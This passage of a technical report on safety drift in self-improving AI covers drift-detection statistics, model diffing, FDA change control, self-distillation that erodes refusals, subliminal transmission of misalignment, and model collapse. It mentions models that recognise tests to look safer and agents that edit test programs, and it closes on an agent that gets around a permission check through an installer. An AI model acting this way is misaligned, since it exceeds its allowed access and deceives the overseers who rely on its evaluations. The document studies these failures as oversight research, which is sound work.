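The distance a system moves grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all go in the same direction, but typically only with the square root of that number if their directions are random. A hundred steps of a tenth of a point, each equally likely to go up or down, typically move a system by about one point. If all of them go down, they move it by ten points.

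Random variation can hide a trend for a long time. Suppose an agent's score moves up or down at random by about 0.1 points each night, with a downward trend of 0.01 points a night. On any one night, the random change is ten times as large as the trend, and the trend would still be hidden after a month. After 100 nights, the total decline from the trend and the typical net random change are both one point. After 400 nights, the decline is four points and the typical net random change is two.

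Gong and colleagues propose a measurement that could reveal a direction of drift sooner. It compares the average risk of the updater's proposals with the average risk of those the evaluator accepted. If one proposal leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and an equally likely one in 30%, the average is 20%. If the evaluator always picks the second, its choices add ten percentage points of risk. Operators can average this difference over all the evaluator's choices, but only if they also keep and test the rejected proposals. This gives them a reason to keep failed proposals, which the coding agent deletes.

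All of this assumes that the steps are independent and that their average size stays constant, and real systems may break both assumptions. Let $x_t$ be the number of points lost after $t$ cycles, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + 0.5$$

With $a = 1$, the system loses half a point every cycle, or ten points after 20 cycles. If something in the loop restores a tenth of the accumulated loss each cycle, so that $a = 0.9$, the loss is 4.4 points after 20 cycles and never exceeds five. If each loss makes the next one larger, so that $a = 1.1$, the loss after 20 cycles is 28.6 points. A model that trains on its own increasingly lax answers might behave this way. The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first few cycles, when all three lose about half a point per cycle. Experiments must determine which value of $a$ fits real systems, and the next two sections present the measured curves.

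Drift doesn't always proceed at a steady pace. A rate can't fall below zero, so a steady decline must eventually slow down. One update may also cause a larger change than all the others combined, as emergent misalignment does. Changes can also interact. A tool that sends email may be harmless, and so may a rule that lets the agent act without asking at night, but an agent with both can send email while nobody is watching. Gong and colleagues list this among their open problems, since nobody yet knows which safety properties survive when an operator combines updates that each passed a test separately.

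### A loss that neighbouring versions don't show

Suppose that a chat model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers the other 5%. Each cycle lowers the refusal rate by half a percentage point, so after 40 cycles the model refuses 75% and answers 25%, five times as many as at first. The operator tests every version on 500 requests and raises an alarm when the refusal rate has fallen by more than two standard errors, a common rule for separating real changes from chance.

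The standard error is the typical size of the luck in a result. For one version tested on 500 requests, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.0097$$

or about one point. A comparison of two versions includes the luck of both tests. For the first version and the second,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.945 \times 0.055}{500}} \approx 0.0141$$

Two standard errors are therefore 2.8 points, and the real fall is 0.5. The alarm goes off only if random variation adds the other 2.3 points, which happens about 5% of the time. That probability declines to about 3.5% by the fortieth cycle, because results vary more as the refusal rate moves away from 100%. Over 40 cycles, the operator can expect about 1.6 alarms. A model that didn't change at all would set off 0.9 on average, so one or two alarms would not make anybody suspicious.

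If the operator compares each version with the saved first one, the real difference between them grows by half a point per cycle, while the threshold hardly changes.

| Cycle | True refusal rate | Fall since previous version | Alarm threshold (previous version) | Fall since first version | Alarm threshold (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
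| 6 | 92.0% | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 91.5% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 85.0% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 75.0% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 4.3 |

Between the sixth and seventh cycles, the fall since the first version grows past the threshold. A single test then has about an even chance of triggering the alarm. By the tenth cycle the chance is about 85%, but the model by then answers twice as many harmful requests as it did originally. The warning is therefore early only compared with the other method.

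The operator could instead try to see each step as it happens. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 94.5%, the number of requests per version has to be

$$n = \frac{(2 + 0.84)^2\,(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.945 \times 0.055)}{0.005^2} \approx 32{,}000$$

The 2 is the alarm threshold in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of exceeding it. Detecting a step half as large would take about four times as many requests.

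Using the same 500 requests every time reduces the effect of luck, because both versions face the same easy and hard cases. But it doesn't make a half-point difference between consecutive versions reliable evidence of drift, since half a point is only two or three requests out of 500. Even if three answers change from refusal to compliance and none change back, the chance of that is one in eight when changes in either direction are equally likely, the same as getting three heads in a row.

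Testing the first version thoroughly is more useful, since the operator does that only once and uses the result in every later comparison. With 10,000 requests for the first version and 500 for each later one, the alarm is expected at the fifth cycle instead of the seventh. Thorough testing also makes a misleading reference score less likely. If the first version scored 97% by luck, every later version will look worse than it is, and the operator may see forty false alarms from that one error.

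### Tests that watch the path

Even a comparison with the first version uses only two results and ignores those in between. Cumulative-sum tests, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, use all of them. The operator keeps a running total $C_t$, which starts at zero:

$$C_t = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{t-1} + (\hat p_0 - \hat p_t) - k\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_0$ is the reference version's refusal rate, $\hat p_t$ is the current version's, and $k$ is a small allowance for random variation. The total rises when a version scores worse than the reference by more than $k$, and falls, though never below zero, when a version scores as well as the reference. When the total passes a limit $h$, the operator investigates.

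$k$ is usually set at half a standard error and $h$ at five standard errors, which here means about 0.5 and 4.9 points. If each version scores exactly its true rate, the total over the first five cycles is 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 and 5.0, so it passes the limit at the fifth. The two-standard-error rule with a well-measured reference is just as fast, but on a stable model it gives a false alarm about once every 44 cycles, compared with roughly once every thousand for the cumulative sum with these settings. The cumulative sum gives fewer because it takes several mediocre results in a row, not just one bad one, to set it off. However, it also accumulates errors in the reference. If the first version's measured rate is one point too high, an unchanged model adds half a point to the total every cycle and sets off the alarm after about ten cycles.

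A cumulative sum needs one number to follow, and someone has to choose it. The Goal Drift Index in SAHOO, which Sahoo and colleagues published in March 2026, weights its four parts as follows:

$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

The semantic part represents the meaning of the first and current answers as lists of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. The distributional part compares collections of answers in a similar way. The structural part counts features such as length, lines and blocks of code, and the lexical part compares how often each word occurs. Sahoo and colleagues set the alarm threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms.

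Sahoo and colleagues' results suggest that the index is a weak indicator of whether a change is bad. In mathematics, where scores rose by 16.8%, the index averaged 0.330 and the model broke none of the explicit rules they had set. On questions that tested truthfulness, scores rose by only 3.8% and the model broke the rules 170 times, 91 of them by making something up. The index there averaged 0.354, barely higher than in mathematics and well below the threshold, so on its own it would not have flagged the fabrications that the rule checks found.

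This is to be expected from a measure of how different two texts are. "I will ask before deleting the files" and "I will not ask before deleting the files" differ by one word. They have the same format and nearly the same vocabulary, and methods that represent meaning as numbers often place such sentences close together.

Sahoo and colleagues also ran no comparison without their safeguards. They write that unmonitored self-improvement would likely drift more, but they didn't measure it, so their experiment can't show that the safeguards limited drift. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit of twenty cycles, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Their approach is still worth keeping because it combines a broad index, which might pick up a change nobody thought to look for, with specific rules for the things the operator already knows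 to care about.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Standard tests measure only what somebody thought to measure. In a research agenda from the time of ChatGPT 3.5, Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler proposed starting instead from the differences between two versions of a model. They would collect many conversations from before and after further training, have a program group them by topic and attitude, and ask another model to label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the newer version, training may have made the model speak more favourably of geese, a change nobody would have written a test for.

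They acknowledged that the same newer version might also supply 90% of the negative statements about geese, which would mean only that it talks about geese more. Automatic sorting also tends to pick up quirks of phrasing and often puts opposite opinions in one group. Today's much stronger models are probably better at labelling and checking such groups, but a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations will still be missing from any sample of ordinary size.

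Researchers can also look for changes in the patterns of activity that the model's weights produce. The simplest way is to track one important internal feature. The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o is a natural candidate, since it was involved in misbehaviour on many subjects. An operator could run the same prompts through every version and record how strongly the feature responds, perhaps applying a cumulative sum to the results.

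A broader method trains a single dictionary of features on the activity of both versions at once, so that each feature has a strength in the old version and in the new one. Reviewers can start with the features that are strong in only one version. This can reveal a change even if nobody guessed what it would concern, and the model doesn't have to show the behaviour in a test.

These methods have gaps. A person or a model still has to decide what a feature means. Gong and colleagues cite work that found several overlapping features behind refusal, so the one an operator monitors may stay strong while another weakens. A feature located in one model may have no counterpart in a successor that a company trains from scratch. Internal features also don't cover the scaffold, where an agent can change its behaviour without changing its weights, for example by writing itself a new rule about deleting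 files. The tools for checking the scaffold are older and better. A program can list every line that differs between two versions of the code, though someone still has to read the list.

### How the FDA handles cumulative change

Manufacturers of medical devices also often make small changes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide when the changes add up to something it should review. Many devices reach the market through a notification called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation quoted in the FDA's guidance on software requires a new notification for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers make smaller changes without a new notification.

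According to an older FDA explanation of the procedure, a manufacturer may make a number of changes to a device without a new notification, but each time it should compare the changed device with the one the agency most recently cleared. If it compared each version only with the one before, small steps could take the device any distance from the cleared version. The FDA's current guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), was not meant to change policy significantly. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together. Assessing them together can catch interactions. For example, a smaller battery and a brighter screen may each be acceptable in a portable heart monitor, but the monitor may not run through the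 night with both.

Once the FDA clears a changed device, that device becomes the new reference for comparison, and a long series of clearances can lead far from the original. Critics call this "predicate creep". But someone outside the company reviews each new reference before it takes effect, which didn't happen in the customer-database example.

This arrangement is awkward for AI, because a company that retrains its software every month might need a new review every month. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer includes the plan in its first application, and the FDA authorises the later changes in advance (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan describes the intended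 modifications and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

A plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that the share of strokes each new version finds in a sealed set of scans is no more than one percentage point below the authorised version's. Even after a hundred retrainings, the total loss on that test can't exceed one point, apart from chance variation in the measurement. The manufacturer also commits to the test before it knows the results, when it has no finished product waiting to pass it.

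An operator could write a similar plan for a self-improving agent, but it would be harder. The stroke software's makers know what they intend to change, whereas the coding agent invents its own changes. Its owners would have to specify which parts it may change and which properties must stay within set bounds of the first version, without knowing what the changes will be. The FDA also deals with an identifiable manufacturer that can lose its licence. The regulation behind the 510(k) creates legally enforceable duties, but the FDA's guidance does not, as Knobbe Martens, another law firm, points out.

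### What the tests miss

A fixed set of tests keeps results comparable over many cycles, but it covers less of what the system can do as the system gains abilities. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent tested for bypassing permission checks. If a later version learns to edit the test program itself, the old tests will not detect this, and the agent's measured risk may stay flat or fall. They recommend adding new tests while keeping the old ones, and scoring some of the same versions with both. Without that overlap, an operator who finds more faults because the tests are broader may conclude that the system is getting worse.

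Operators can't calculate how much their tests have missed, because they can count only the faults they have found. If they find 40, they can't tell whether that is most of the faults or a small fraction. A larger test doesn't solve this if the added items measure the same behavior. For example, a test of 32,000 harmful requests can give a very precise refusal rate without showing whether the model has begun to flatter its users.

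A larger sample does not correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it expects a test. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in tests and 75% in ordinary use. With 32,000 test requests, the standard error is only about 0.12 points, but the result overstates ordinary refusals by 20 points. Comparison with the reference version helps if that first version had the same gap, because the errors cancel. The comparison fails if the gap develops over later cycles. A model that gradually gets better at recognising tests could lose 20 points of real refusals over 40 cycles while every comparison in the table above shows no change.

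Gong and colleagues recommend tests that the system has never seen, run in isolation, with tight limits on who can see the evaluator. Operators can also compare samples of real use with the test results, since such a model would behave differently in the two. Sahoo and colleagues concede that a system designed to evade their detectors might succeed. Neither group has measured how often a self-improving system would start to behave this way without anyone intending it.

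## Drift in weights: models trained on their own outputs

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) measured losses in real models of about the same size as in the hypothetical chat model, whose refusal rate fell by half a point every cycle. They trained two open models on the models' own answers to 20 harmful requests, which both had at first refused or answered safely. After 120 small updates, one model complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 31% before training.

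### How a model teaches itself

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher sees an extra piece of text. Developers use this to make the benefit of that text permanent. For example, if a model writes better code after reading an error message, they can train it to write the better code without the message.

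Suppose the request is "How can I break into a locked place without being noticed?" and the extra text, or cue, is the single word "Excellent". With the cue in view, the model first writes an answer, which at this stage is a refusal. It then goes through the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the cue and once without it. Training adjusts the weights slightly to move the probabilities without the cue towards those with it. The adjusted model then repeats the process on the next request, as both teacher and student.

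Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f)} \left[ \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\bigl( \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \bigr) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $f$ is the cue, $y$ is the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The model's probabilities for the next token are $\pi_\theta$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers the teacher might write. The bar over $\theta$ means that training holds the teacher's side fixed during the update, since otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the cue.

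This is the off-policy version: the student learns from answers the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer without the cue. The teacher sees the cue after the answer and only supplies the probabilities for the student to imitate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the procedure recursive because the teacher is always the latest version of the model. Each update is a very small cycle, and the loop has no evaluator, so it keeps every change.

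### Safe answers, unsafe models

The two models were Phi-4 and Qwen3, each with 14 billion weights. Another AI model wrote the 20 requests, which covered weapons, violence, crime, hacking, self-harm and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The cues were "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". To measure compliance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that includes none of the training requests.

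With the cue "Excellent", off-policy training raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. The cue "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests, raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training had a weaker effect, with compliance of 47–57% for "Excellent" and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". The control cue lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged.

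Phi-4 reached 94% after four passes through the 20 requests, or 80 updates, and Qwen3 needed six passes. The average rise per update was 0.85 points for Phi-4 and 0.55 for Qwen3. On a test of 440 questions, the two-standard-error threshold is about six points, so an operator comparing neighbouring versions would have seen nothing unusual. But the average rise per pass was at least 11 points, so a refusal test after every pass would probably have caught it. Tests of ability would not have caught it, because the models did no worse than before on school mathematics problems or on a test of following explicit instructions.

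Few developers would train a model by repeatedly replying "Excellent", so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested feedback from two simulated users, both played by a smaller model. One was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both accepted refusals and at first praised them, for instance with "I appreciate the clear and firm response". Qwen3's compliance still rose, to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

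These users also had instructions to give only positive feedback, so when the model began to comply, they praised that too. The results may therefore reflect the effect of approving everything more than the effect of praising refusals. In the off-policy runs, the users spoke before the answer and said they liked clear, useful explanations, which could have favoured explaining over refusing.

Training can have the same effect when all the requests are harmless, but only some requests seem to cause it. In preliminary trials, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no misalignment from randomly generated harmless requests. They then searched these requests for ones whose updates would do damage. For each request, they estimated how far one update would push the model towards a misaligned model's answers to harmful questions and away from its original refusals. They trained on the requests with the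 highest scores and repeated the search every 20 steps. In off-policy training, compliance reached 70% for Phi-4 and 83% for Qwen3.

An operator is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident, because the search needed an already misaligned model as a guide. But the result means that reading the training requests or the answers is not enough to rule out harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a developer who selects requests for some other reason, such as better coding, would unintentionally include damaging ones.

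The headline figures somewhat exaggerate how harmful the models were. SORRY-Bench counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. On StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are, the models trained on selected harmless requests averaged only 21% and 24% of the maximum. One misaligned Qwen3 model recommended a broadsword and obsidian-tipped arrows for killing a polar bear, although it also wrote an organised plan for running a network of hijacked computers. For each setting, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported the pass with the highest combined misalignment score on a validation set, after discarding versions that wrote gibberish in more than 5% of answers. This is a reasonable way to test whether the effect exists, but it overstates what an operator who stopped training at an arbitrary point would see.

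### A shift in the first few words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's opening tokens, and that recursion amplifies the change. Suppose a model opens 95% of its answers to harmful requests with "I'm sorry", and the cue lowers this by half a percentage point. If the teacher never changes, the student moves to 94.5% and stops, because the loss is then zero. If the student becomes the next teacher, the cue lowers the figure again, to 94%, and it keeps falling with each new teacher.

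Two pieces of evidence support this. First, as training went on, the trained model's probabilities moved further from the original model's, mostly in the first few tokens. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those tokens, so a small change there could undo a lot of it. Second, compliance did not rise when the off-policy training was repeated with the teacher frozen at the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original 20 safe answers lowered compliance slightly, so the same starting answers did damage only when the teacher kept changing.

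One of their own checks is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account. When they put "Excellent" or "I like Owls" into the original model's context without any training, it complied with harmful requests as often as before or less often. Amplifying that effect should produce more refusals. So if something grows from round to round, it must be some other feature of the openings. Perhaps the cue makes refusals warmer in tone, and an answer that doesn't begin with "I'm sorry" is easier to turn into compliance later. Nobody has tested this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they have only an initial hypothesis about the cause.

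They also found that the effect grew with size across six Qwen3 models. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, and rose by 64 points in the largest, with 32 billion. They attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to what is in their context. But the smaller models complied more to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise, which could account for part of the trend. It would be risky to extrapolate from two model families of at most 32 billion weights to the much larger systems that leading companies train.

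If training continues for long enough, a model first refuses, then complies, and finally writes gibberish. Some models just repeat the cue.

### When safety held or improved

Several of the same experiments did not make the models less safe, and some made them safer. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance, in per cent, after training with "Excellent" on different sets of requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report a single range for both models' on-policy results with 20 harmful requests.

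| Requests used in training | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| 20 harmful | 94 | 47–57 | 97 | 47–57 |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 99 | 79 | 88 | 49 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 94 | 98 | 84 | 48 |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 90 | 75 | 72 | 14 |
| Harmless, with the highest damage scores | 70 | 70 | 83 | 53 |
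| 20 harmless, with the lowest damage scores | 55 | 47 | 28 | 23 |

The clearest improvement is Qwen3's fall from 31% to 14%. Its StrongREJECT score also fell, from 10.6% to 1.7%. The improvement is more striking because the choice of pass favoured misalignment, so the other eligible passes presumably scored no worse on the validation questions. However, it comes from one training run. The settings also varied between cells, so the table can't show how much each extra harmless request improves safety. For example, the learning rate in Phi-4's worst on-policy run, where half the requests were harmless, was five times as high as in the run with only harmful requests.

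The last row shows a test of whether the damage score could work as a safety filter. It worked for Qwen3, whose compliance fell in both versions of the training, but Phi-4's compliance roughly doubled after training on requests that should have been the safest available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report a preliminary finding that random harmless requests cause no misalignment, but they give no figures. The Phi-4 result is hard to reconcile with that finding, though their trials may have been shorter. Until someone repeats those trials, it seems unwise to assume that random harmless requests are safe for every model.

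Developers have also used distillation to make models safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount that researchers in 2021 distilled a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers into a model's weights, and that Meta used a similar technique in the safety training of Llama 2. Like the control cue, the cue in these cases is a request for the behaviour the developer wants. Results with other kinds of feedback are weaker. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on conversations with users and found that self-distillation did little to improve alignment.

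The frozen teacher and the control cue held the model near its starting behaviour or pushed it towards refusing. Keeping old data can have a similar effect. Pope cites work at Meta in which a model kept almost all its performance on earlier tasks because each new round of training included 1% of the earlier data. That result concerns skills, but an operator could try the same with a fixed set of approved refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mixtures didn't test this, because the harmless requests were questions like "How many days are in a leap year?" and the latest model always wrote the answers. Pope also warns that biases can build up in the retained data if earlier choices about what to keep influence later ones.

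The Misevolution study, which the next section covers, tested safety in other models that trained on their own data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

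Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had this teacher write number lists. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic test, the misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning. Cloud and colleagues discarded 56% of these solutions because the answer was wrong or another model judged the text suspicious. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

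The trait passes reliably only if teacher and student start from the same weights, or from weights that produce closely matched behaviour. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably do so. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any model could learn to decode. Further evidence is that GPT-4.1 nano showed no new preference when it had the same data in its context but did not train on it.

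Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the condition. For a simple measure of error, the squared difference between outputs, the reasoning is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, with $\eta$ as the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

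$$\Delta \cdot \bigl(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\bigr) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the inputs were about. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails.

The theorem covers a single very small training step and does not determine how much of a trait passes on in a full training run. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models the amount depends on details of the training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by a number called the rank. In one test, Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher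 model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly vanished at rank 32 when they removed the standard opening prompt used in training.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. Their evidence doesn't settle whether this is true of the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and all the misaligned students were GPT-4.1. Their evidence also doesn't explain progressive misalignment, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all the weights.

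Successive versions of a self-modifying system usually descend from the same model, so they would often share the starting point that subliminal learning requires. The teacher must also already have the trait, so subliminal learning can spread a fault through a lineage but doesn't explain where the fault came from. Restoring the eleventh version after the twelfth goes wrong will not help much if the operator then trains it on solutions the twelfth wrote, even ones checked and found correct. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and training data come from. They haven't established whether later training on harmless data can reverse the effect.

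### Losing the rare cases

Model collapse is the best-known danger of training on generated data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a series of models first loses the rare parts of the original data and later converges on output that barely resembles it, often with much less variety.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in 10,000, and each model learns from 10,000 texts that its predecessor wrote. The chance that the phrase is missing from all of them is

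$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Even a perfect learner can't reproduce a phrase that never appears in its training data, so once a phrase drops out of the data, it doesn't return. This is the one-way random change mentioned earlier. Imperfect models also add their own errors.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only a little.

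Keeping all of the original data works better still. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors on real stories grew from one generation to the next when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data. For models that generate pictures of faces, errors still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

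For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could calculate the error exactly or bound it. In units of the error that one round of training adds, the totals after $n$ rounds grow as follows:

| What each round trains on | Growth of the error | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated data | $n$ | 100 |
| Only generated data, but more each round | $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ | 5.2 |
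| The original data and all generated data so far | at most $1 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac1{n^2}$ | 1.6 |

The first row shows the steady loss from the earlier calculation with $a = 1$. The total in the last row never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, however long the process runs. The original data limit the total even though they make up a shrinking share of each model's training data.

Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *AI models collapse* found only minor losses with 10% real data, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed proportions don't stop collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that a simplified language model stays close to the first generation only if there is exponentially less generated data than real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse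 as inevitable without real data and typically visible within a few generations when there is too little of it.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. For an operator who compares every version with the first, this is drift that has reached a limit, and whether a doubled error is acceptable depends on the use. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete their real data after every round, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

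Like the loss of a skill, a loss of variety isn't necessarily a safety failure, as Gong and colleagues point out, and none of these experiments measured refusals or honesty. But losing variety may affect safety, because many safety habits, such as asking before deleting the last backup, matter only in unusual situations. If an agent faces that deletion only once in 10,000 jobs, training on records of its own work is a poor way to preserve the habit. The operator could preserve it with little effort by adding a few examples by hand to each round of training.

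### Are changes to data more dangerous than changes to algorithms?

Pope and his co-authors argued, tentatively, that an AI system that improves its training data is riskier than one that improves its training algorithm, meaning the model's architecture, training process and starting weights. They reasoned that most of a model's behaviour comes from its data, while better algorithms tend not to steer it towards particular values. They also thought that AI systems were closer to automating work on data than on algorithms, and that new algorithms were unlikely to interfere disastrously with safety training.

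They illustrated the danger with a model that rewrites its own training texts and removes those it finds "factually implausible". If the model is slightly prejudiced against a group, it will find favourable texts about that group a little less plausible and remove more of those texts. The next model, trained on the remaining texts, will be more prejudiced. Models that score their own training data can form a similar loop.

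Emergent misalignment and the cue experiments both support the first reason. With the algorithm unchanged, replacing "Excellent" with "Do not help with my request" produced a model that refuses at least as often as before, instead of one that complies with nearly everything.

An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a counterexample to the idea that algorithms are neutral. They used the same starting model, requests, cue and safe answers in both cases, and changed only whether the teacher received the updates. Compliance rose when the teacher was updated but not when it was frozen. The updated teacher soon wrote different answers, so Pope could reply that the data did the harm, but those answers were different because of the algorithm. When a model writes its own training data, a change to the procedure changes the data within a few rounds, so it is hard to rank the two separately.

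Subliminal learning is also hard to attribute to either data or algorithms alone. The teacher's numbers are data, but whether they change the student's preferences depends on the student's starting weights and, in open models, on the LoRA rank. Both are algorithmic choices in Pope's sense, and a developer might make either to save money without thinking of it as a safety decision.

The second reason is weaker now. When Pope and his co-authors wrote, language models were far from human level at AI research, but agents now do a good deal of engineering work on training. The third reason concerned changes such as a new architecture. Pope and his co-authors thought models with such changes would still respond to the usual safety training, perhaps after some annoying adjustments, and they may well be right. But self-distillation is a training method that developers adopt to improve abilities,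 and it removed most of the effect of earlier safety training in these two models. Pope and his co-authors had called for experiments on that kind of interference.

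## Drift in memory, tools and code: agents that keep what works

An agent can drift while its weights stay frozen, because it acts on its saved notes, skills and code as well as its training. A saved note is easier to inspect and remove than a change spread over billions of weights, since a person can open the file and delete it. But the agent can write a note without a training run, and a single bad note can affect every later session that reads it.

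### From workaround to skill

Gong and colleagues describe this kind of drift in evolutionary terms. Variation produces candidate changes, selection keeps some of them, and inheritance carries those into later versions. The earlier example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check can involve all three processes.

Suppose the agent has to repair a program that crashes at startup because of a fault in a settings file the agent isn't allowed to edit. On one attempt, the agent asks the owner for access and is still waiting when the time limit runs out. On another, it notices that the installer has wider permissions and uses the installer to rewrite the file, and all the tests pass. The evaluator counts finished jobs and ignores permissions, so it gives the second attempt full marks and the first none.

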